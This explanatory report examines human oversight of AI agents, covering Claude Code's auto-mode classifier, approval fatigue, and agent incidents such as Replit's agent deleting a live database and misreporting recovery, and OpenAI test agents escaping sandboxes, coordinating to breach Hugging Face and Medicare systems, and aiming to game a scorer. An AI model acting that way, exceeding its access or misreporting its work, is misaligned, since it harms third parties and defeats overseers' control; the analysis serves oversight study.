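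*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to review more actions can make an agent less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Its results come from modelling rather than a study of people, but the testers' figures can illustrate the argument. Suppose an agent asks about only a few actions, including half of the dangerous ones, and its user blocks 17% of the dangerous actions she sees. She stops 8.5% of all the dangerous actions. If another agent asks about everything, and its user has already answered more than 50 prompts when a dangerous action comes up, she stops only 5%.

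*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the untested hypothesis that people review approval requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It suggests letting agents carry out low-risk actions freely, requiring them to ask before risky ones, and prohibiting some actions entirely. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review, which extra approval prompts would do little to prevent.

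### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a check by a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. When auto mode appeared as a research preview in March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers, and it is now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

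Each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one for any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from some protected files. Developers can usually review and reverse these edits with version control, software that records every change.
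3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The version of the classifier that Anthropic described in March worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasoned about each flagged action before deciding, which cut that share to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

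The classifier receives the user's messages, the standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence the decision. It also removes tool results so that hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. Without those results, however, the classifier can't check, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel job abc123 found that ID in a search or made it up.

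The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help the user. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job could belong to someone else. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control.

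### What the classifier misses

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the August study, or 89%, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic has reported miss rates from several tests:

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
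| Commands shown to the paid testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company (August) | Not given | 7% |

The tests used different kinds of action and different versions of the classifier, so the rows don't form a trend. Apollo's rate had been 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, partly with attacks Apollo had shared. Apollo also tested the strengthened classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and it caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

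The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real sessions. However, it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its recorded history.

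Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

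The company Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models followed only 0.09% of the attacks when they ran without permission checks, so auto mode had very few left to stop.

A company might hope to get the best of both by having a person review what the classifier allows. If their errors in the August study were independent, the share of dangerous commands that both missed would be

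(1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.89) = 0.864 × 0.11 ≈ 0.095.

That is 9.5%, only slightly better than the classifier's 11% alone, because the testers caught so little.

Anthropic's counts show that the actual overlap was a bit worse. Of the 1,053 commands, the classifier alone blocked 800, the testers alone blocked six, and both blocked 137. Both missed the remaining 110, or 10.4%. The testers blocked only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

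One likely reason is that some commands look harmless to anyone who sees only the text. If many testers saw the same few commands, a single misleading one could account for much of the pattern. In real work, the person and the classifier could also lack the same information, such as the fact that customers are using a database labelled "test".

A reviewer who reads every command carefully could do much better than these testers, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for her. The company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

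### Interrupting a running agent

Users can also watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how often they do, using two sets of records. The Claude Code records covered whole sessions, but overwhelmingly for programming. The other set, a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface for developers, covered thousands of customers' agents, but only one action at a time. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the records instead of having staff read them.

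People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, approving no actions by hand, in about 20% of sessions. People with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures less favourably, as a sign that users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more.

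The data fit Anthropic's account but don't prove it. Experienced users may give Claude harder jobs, which would require more corrections even if they didn't watch it more closely. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, so the curve may partly reflect which users keep using Claude rather than changes in their habits.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Much of this is ordinary steering, and the study doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped in time.

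On Anthropic's public interface, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some form of human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, but some customers may also review an agent's work later in ways that Anthropic can't observe.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. That is reassuring for a single action but less so for a long job. If each of 100 actions had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be

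1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long jobs would contain none and others several. Most irreversible actions are also legitimate. The calculation shows only that many jobs can need care even when a small share of actions is irreversible.

Supervising an agent live takes time and attention. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and an agent can do damage with a single click before anyone reacts.

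Some products offer little chance to intervene. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents at the end of 2025 and found documented controls for pausing or stopping 20 of them. Four products that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a company could only stop all its agents at once or withdraw them from use.

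The Index also placed products on the scale from L1 to L5, the most autonomous level:

| Type of product | Usual autonomy level | Typical supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1–L3 | The agent does one set of actions, then waits for the user |
| Browser agents | L4–L5 | Some ask before logins or payments, and some can't be steered until they finish |
| Business platforms, while people set up an agent | L1–L2 | People choose its triggers, actions and limits |
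| Business platforms, once the agent is running | L3–L5 | Events such as a new e-mail can start it without anyone present |

Among the browser agents, only Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent were hard for users to steer during a task. Five of the 30 products, including ChatGPT Agent, had a "watch mode" that let users follow critical actions live. These findings come from public documents, so a product with no documented stop button may still have one, but users may not find it in an emergency.

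### Questions from the agent and logs

An agent can stop itself to ask a question, which doesn't require the user to pay attention until it asks. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 11% of stops it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

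Claude asks more often on hard tasks, which suggests that it responds to its own uncertainty to some extent. As Anthropic acknowledges, this doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments. An agent that is confident but wrong, for example, has no reason to ask.

In February, Anthropic encouraged developers to train models to ask when they are uncertain. According to the current documentation, however, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's request calls for them. This makes long unattended jobs possible, but it also removes some of the checks that Anthropic counted in the agent's favour in its February study. The user therefore relies more on the classifier, which looks for dangerous actions and may not detect a safe approach that the user doesn't want.

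Logs are the last chance to find an error. In the kettle example, a log might show that the agent opened the March receipt and requested a refund on the wrong order. The request has already been sent by then, but the customer may still be able to cancel it before she posts the parcel. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let people undo an agent's other actions as well as its code changes, so they don't have to catch every mistake beforehand.

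A useful log records tool calls and their results as well as the agent's own account, because OpenAI has found that its recent models sometimes leave known obstacles out of their reports. Ten products in the Index provided detailed action records and visible reasoning, while six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

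### The argument over full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed existing agents and research to examine how greater autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. An error that would only produce a wrong answer in a model that writes text can lead an agent to take a series of wrong actions. An attacker who takes over an agent can also do more with it if it has more autonomy.

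Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, including saving time and helping people with disabilities, but find no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Some researchers want fully autonomous AI because it might help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even highly capable AI should leave people some control.

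The conclusion that risk rises with an agent's autonomy comes from reasoning about possible harms, not from measuring how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. It is plausible when the model and tools stay the same, but a capable agent working alone could be safer than a weak one whose user approves everything without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent in two ways. Their text describes one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", while their table of levels describes, more broadly, a model that creates and executes new code. Claude Code fits the broader definition every time it writes and runs a program, even if the user approves each step. Under the narrower definition, rules that forbid certain actions and a sandbox it can't escape would keep it in the semi-autonomous category, which they prefer. The narrower definition supports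 their argument better, since the broader one would rule out ordinary coding agents that people can readily control.

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The August study partly supports this, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents can work longer without interruption.

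Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for approval of every action either. They call for reliable ways to override an agent, clear limits on what it may do, and methods for verifying that it can't get around those limits. Both positions could therefore accept an agent that works unattended within firm limits. They differ more over how much control a person can safely give up. Auto mode makes that question more pressing because when the classifier allows an action, no person has approved it and there may be nobody watching.

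Anthropic would have a stronger case for monitoring if it tested how many harmful actions people stop by watching, as it did with approval prompts. Until then, users can't assume they will notice a harmful action in time. If they want to be certain of controlling an action, such as deleting a database, they can set Claude Code to forbid it or to require a prompt for it, even in auto mode. They are also more likely to pay attention to a few such prompts than to hundreds of routine ones.

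## Incidents, disclosure and legal responsibility

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a company's live database although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to stop making changes. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software companies, was building an app with the agent and describing the experience on X. The agent erased records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

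Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him that nobody could restore the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when a query returned no results. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text. The agent's permissions explain more, since the freeze existed only in the conversation and the agent could still change the live database.

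Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company had begun separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

Lemkin was an ordinary customer using the product as sold, but the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened while AI companies were testing their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

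### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and use a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had left out the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access.

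According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been getting around both restrictions since May. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. By 26 May, an agent had used the same service to reach the internet. On 4 July, heavy use by agents took the service down. Security staff removed exposed login details and rebuilt it, and OpenAI restarted its tests. OpenAI dates the rebuild to 8 July, and agents regained internet access and set up a new message board that same day.

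Two days later an agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them on the board. Over the next few days agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected more credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and the research group Redwood Research, which examined the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

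Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was responsible. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used an open model on their own computers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

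OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, nine days after the agents shared the login details, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. They could have known much sooner, because a team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know what this activity meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

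#### Why the agents did it

In its first statement, OpenAI described the agents as being after the test's solutions. Later investigations found that most agents already had the hidden answers, which they had obtained by cheating. Some had read a public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way. According to Greenblatt, the agents most often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking in to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The break-in didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer.

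Impossible tasks contributed a lot to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

Some agents refused, writing that the attack was unethical or outside their task. One that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused because nobody had authorised it, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. It treated a message from an agent it didn't know as permission, much as an agent does when it follows hostile instructions on a web page, although in this case no outsider was attacking.

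#### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI locked away the research model, built more isolated sandboxes and began rewarding models in training for stopping safely when a task is broken. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of tool-using agents' written reasoning during training and evaluation. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

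OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it had used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different incident.

METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. But their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned repairs, so the public depends on OpenAI for information about those subjects, and on Hugging Face for information about its own servers.

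### The Medicare files

While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI discovered an earlier incident from 18 June. An unreleased model searching for answers during an evaluation had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI said the model reached no personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

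OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without that e-mail. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

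Kwon said the delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts first, and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with the other side's technical staff. He conceded that neither reason was good enough. The company now notifies an affected organisation even when it has only some of the facts.

OpenAI has also added an alarm that goes off when a model under test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that the alarm let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, much faster than the earlier 84 days. That was the week before the hearing, in late September, so OpenAI's agents were still getting into systems they shouldn't have accessed more than two months after the Hugging Face incident.

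OpenAI is still searching for older cases. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models review about 50 petabytes of records, and it had notified more than 100 organisations.

### Test conditions and customer use

OpenAI found that adding the missing safeguards, ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions, could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The July attack is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often a customer's shopping agent will break into a website. But those safeguards did not protect Hugging Face and Medicare, which were not part of the test and did not know about it.

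It is also hard to calculate a failure rate from incident reports, because companies rarely publish how many runs went well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, does publish its total. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8% of runs, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

The 19 unsanctioned actions were concentrated in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been distributed at random, they would have occurred in about 18 runs. Either some tasks make this behaviour more likely, or an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action is more likely to take another. In both cases, stopping a run at the first unsanctioned action would prevent many of the others.

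The three breaches share some causes. Each agent could reach something its job didn't require, either a live database or the open internet. Isolation was also weak. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a service that did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes a simpler failure in Anthropic's own tests. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

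The two 2026 breaches were detected late but Lemkin's case was not, probably because the harm was of a different kind. A customer soon notices when a database is deleted, but an agent that only reads files leaves them in place, so the owner has to find the intrusion in a log.

### How long disclosure takes

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. By 30 October 2026 it listed 59 cases, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

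Manifold benefits when companies worry about agents, but its median delay may well be too low because the ledger can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet, which have the longest delays.

The figure also combines the time a company takes to discover an incident with the time it takes to report it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the incident and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but a reporting deadline would shorten only the second. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay.

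Nobody has a settled count of incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In the TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga puts the number disclosed by four large AI companies at roughly 30 and the likely total above 80. These counts use different definitions, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Most organisations that run agents have made no comparable search.

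METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would be much more than METR and Redwood could do in August. Companies have a reason to resist, since training data and unreleased models are among their most valuable secrets.

Routine safety testing is even less visible than incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in their index. Businesses therefore often have to choose between agents without knowing how they behaved in their developers' own tests.

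### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, before any of that summer's breaches, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it as guidance for organisations adopting agents. The text on the Australian Signals Directorate's website advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since the organisation might be able to simplify or drop the process instead.

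The guidance describes several hypothetical failures. In one, a company gives an agent write access to all its computers so that it can install security updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over them. In another, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

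To prevent such failures, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and widening its access in stages. The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and should require it for any that are high-impact or hard to reverse. Agents should have no write access to logs.

This is sound advice for a company like Lemkin's. But restricting agents to low-risk tasks is much stricter than current practice, since companies already let them change working software. The agencies also rely heavily on human approval, though requiring it only for high-impact actions should limit approval fatigue.

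#### Ten practices for testing powerful agents

On 16 October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second set of advice, for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the document defines an "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definition as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

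The ten practices cover how to handle an incident, from preparation to reporting. The events at OpenAI that summer predate the practices, but comparing the two gives an idea of what the practices would require.

| Stage | What operators should do | OpenAI in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1–2) | Limit access, expect agents to find and exploit flaws often, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk | Sandboxes could reach a service with its own internet connection |
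| Detect (3–4) | Monitor agents' reasoning and actions as well as the network, and keep agents away from the monitors | Monitoring of written reasoning did not run on these tests |
| Respond (5–6) | Preserve evidence, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones | OpenAI began stopping test runs on 19 July |
| Recover (7) | Before restarting, verify that the new controls would have caught the incident | After the outage, agents regained internet access on the day of the rebuild |
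| Report (8–10) | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public | OpenAI disclosed its role the day after tracing the attack to its agents |

Practice 7 might have mattered most. OpenAI's staff repaired the damage from the July outage without understanding that agents had been communicating through the service. If they had replayed the earlier activity against the rebuilt version, they would have had a good chance of finding that agents could still communicate through it.

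The word "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker directs. If a hostile web page makes an agent send out private data, the document counts the action as instructed, so the event isn't a control incident. This separates two problems with different remedies, but it could confuse a company that has lost data and doesn't yet know why. The TechRadar article also objects that the document neglects the organisations that agents break into. The article recommends that these organisations keep their own logs for longer and verify an agent's account of its actions. That advice would have been useful to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

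*National Law Review* calls the October document the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of agents, but the five countries' guidance had appeared more than five months earlier. Both documents are voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. Australia is also considering mandatory reporting. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add a part on AI systems that malfunction or are misused.

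### Pauses in training and release

As part of its response to the July attack, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests. It halted its external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

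OpenAI soon stopped work again after an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The company ended that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, promising to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

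OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, so at least some of the suspended work had presumably resumed by then. A pause gives a company time to fix safety problems, but the company decides when it has fixed enough, and a rival that keeps working gains an advantage in the meantime. The October practices would involve outside auditors in that decision, but companies are not required to invite them.

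### Who may have to answer for the harm

In the July attack, OpenAI had made the model, built the scaffold and set the agents to work. In everyday use these roles often belong to different companies. Suppose the kettle shop runs a returns agent with a model from one supplier and a scaffold from another, and the agent pays a customer's refund to a stranger. Any of four parties might be at fault:

| Party | A possible fault |
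|---|---|
| Model maker | It knew the model tended to mix up accounts and didn't warn anyone |
| Scaffold builder | Its software failed to enforce the limits the shop had set |
| Deployer (the shop) | It gave the agent access to every customer's payment details |
| User (the customer) | She gave the wrong order number |

The customer would most naturally turn to the shop, because she has a contract with it and may not know who its suppliers are. The shop could then try to recover its loss from them, depending on its own contracts.

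In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but a page on the same site ruled out refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

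The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. But if a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer, it should arguably also be responsible for what the software does with her money.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This can cover everyone in the table. The injured person still has to prove her case, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or share the fault with someone else.

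Much may therefore depend on what a careful company should have foreseen. In June 2026 a developer could argue that nobody expected a model under test to enter a government portal. That argument is much harder to make now that the incidents are public and three US agencies tell operators to expect agents to exploit flaws frequently. In *National Law Review*, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green predict that the October practices will become the benchmark for reasonable conduct. The document setting out those practices states that it is not legal guidance, and no court has to adopt it, but a judge with no other standard for testing agents might well consult it.

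Criminal law fits these cases less well. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, and its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The US hacking law punishes intentional access. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated an agent as its user's tool. By analogy, OpenAI would have entered Hugging Face's servers, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended to. Australia's government is still considering whether the Medicare breach broke the country's laws.

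#### The European duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too readily. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An approval prompt that an employee accepts without checking the proposed action probably would not meet these requirements.

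These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The kettle agent would probably fall outside both groups. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to reject job applicants can count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Act and take on heavier duties, even if it only wrote the agent's instructions.

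All these rules depend on being able to establish what happened. The five countries' guidance warns that when several agents contribute to a payment, each with its own log and hidden reasoning, it may be hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. Under the October practices, operators should keep tamper-resistant records of tool calls, including rejected ones. A shop that rents its agent may hold few such records itself, so it would need a contract that gives it access to them.

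## From software agents to robots

A robot that chooses its own movements is a physical agent, and so is a self-driving car. Developers now build many robots from the same kind of model that runs software agents. However, the objects around a robot can move while the model is computing, and a robot's mistakes can be harder to undo. The kettle shop can usually recover a refund that went to the wrong account, but not a kettle that its warehouse robot drops and breaks.

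### From camera image to movement

Suppose a robot arm has to put a returned kettle into a box. Its software may be a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The cameras take pictures, and sensors report the position of each joint.
2. The model receives both, along with the instruction "put the kettle in the box".
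3. The model computes a short run of commands, known as an action chunk. Each command tells the joints where to go and the gripper how far to open.
4. A controller, which is ordinary software, sends the commands to the motors at a fixed rate.
5. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

This is the agent loop with motor commands in place of tool calls, except that the model chooses many actions from a single observation. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes the general rule, in which the robot executes the first s commands in a chunk of H, where s is at most H, and then gets a new chunk. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 lasts one second if the robot executes all of it.

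### When the kettle moves

Suppose the model takes 0.1 seconds to compute each chunk and the robot stands still while it waits. Someone nudges the kettle just after the cameras take a picture. The robot waits for the chunk, spends a second reaching for the old position, takes a new picture and waits again. It starts to correct its movement after

0.1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.2 seconds.

On a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimetres a second, the kettle would travel 24 centimetres during the 1.2-second delay. If the robot executed only 25 commands from each chunk, the delay would fall to 0.7 seconds, but the robot would pause to compute about twice as often.

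Developers can remove the pauses by having the model compute the next chunk while the robot finishes the current one. In this example, the longest delay falls only from 1.2 seconds to 1.1, because the robot still takes one picture a second. *FASTER* (2026) argues that earlier research focused on smooth movement between chunks and often overlooked how fast a robot reacts.

Computing each new chunk while the robot moves also means that part of the chunk is out of date by the time it is ready. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* cites a version of the OpenVLA model that still needed at least 321 milliseconds on a data-centre chip after its developers had optimised it for speed. At 50 commands a second, the robot executes 16 commands in that time. To avoid both pauses and overlap, the model would have to finish within one command interval, which is 20 milliseconds at this rate.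 *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes this as practically unattainable.

The new chunk may also conflict with the old one. If the old chunk was taking the arm to the left of the box and the new one would take it to the right, switching partway could drive the arm into the box. Some methods therefore make the new chunk continue from the commands already under way. *F2F-AP* (2026) instead has the model predict how the scene will look when the robot acts. This should work better for a kettle moving steadily on a conveyor than for one that somebody knocks without warning.

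*πR²* (2026) updates its data on the robot's joint positions more often than it processes images. As the basic delay rose from one control step to three, the score of a method that only smoothed the joins between movements fell from 0.36 to 0.19, while that of *πR²* went from 0.43 to 0.45. Smooth movement evidently didn't make up for old information. The comparison favours the new method at long delays, though, because its joint data were never more than one step old, while the older method's were up to six steps old.

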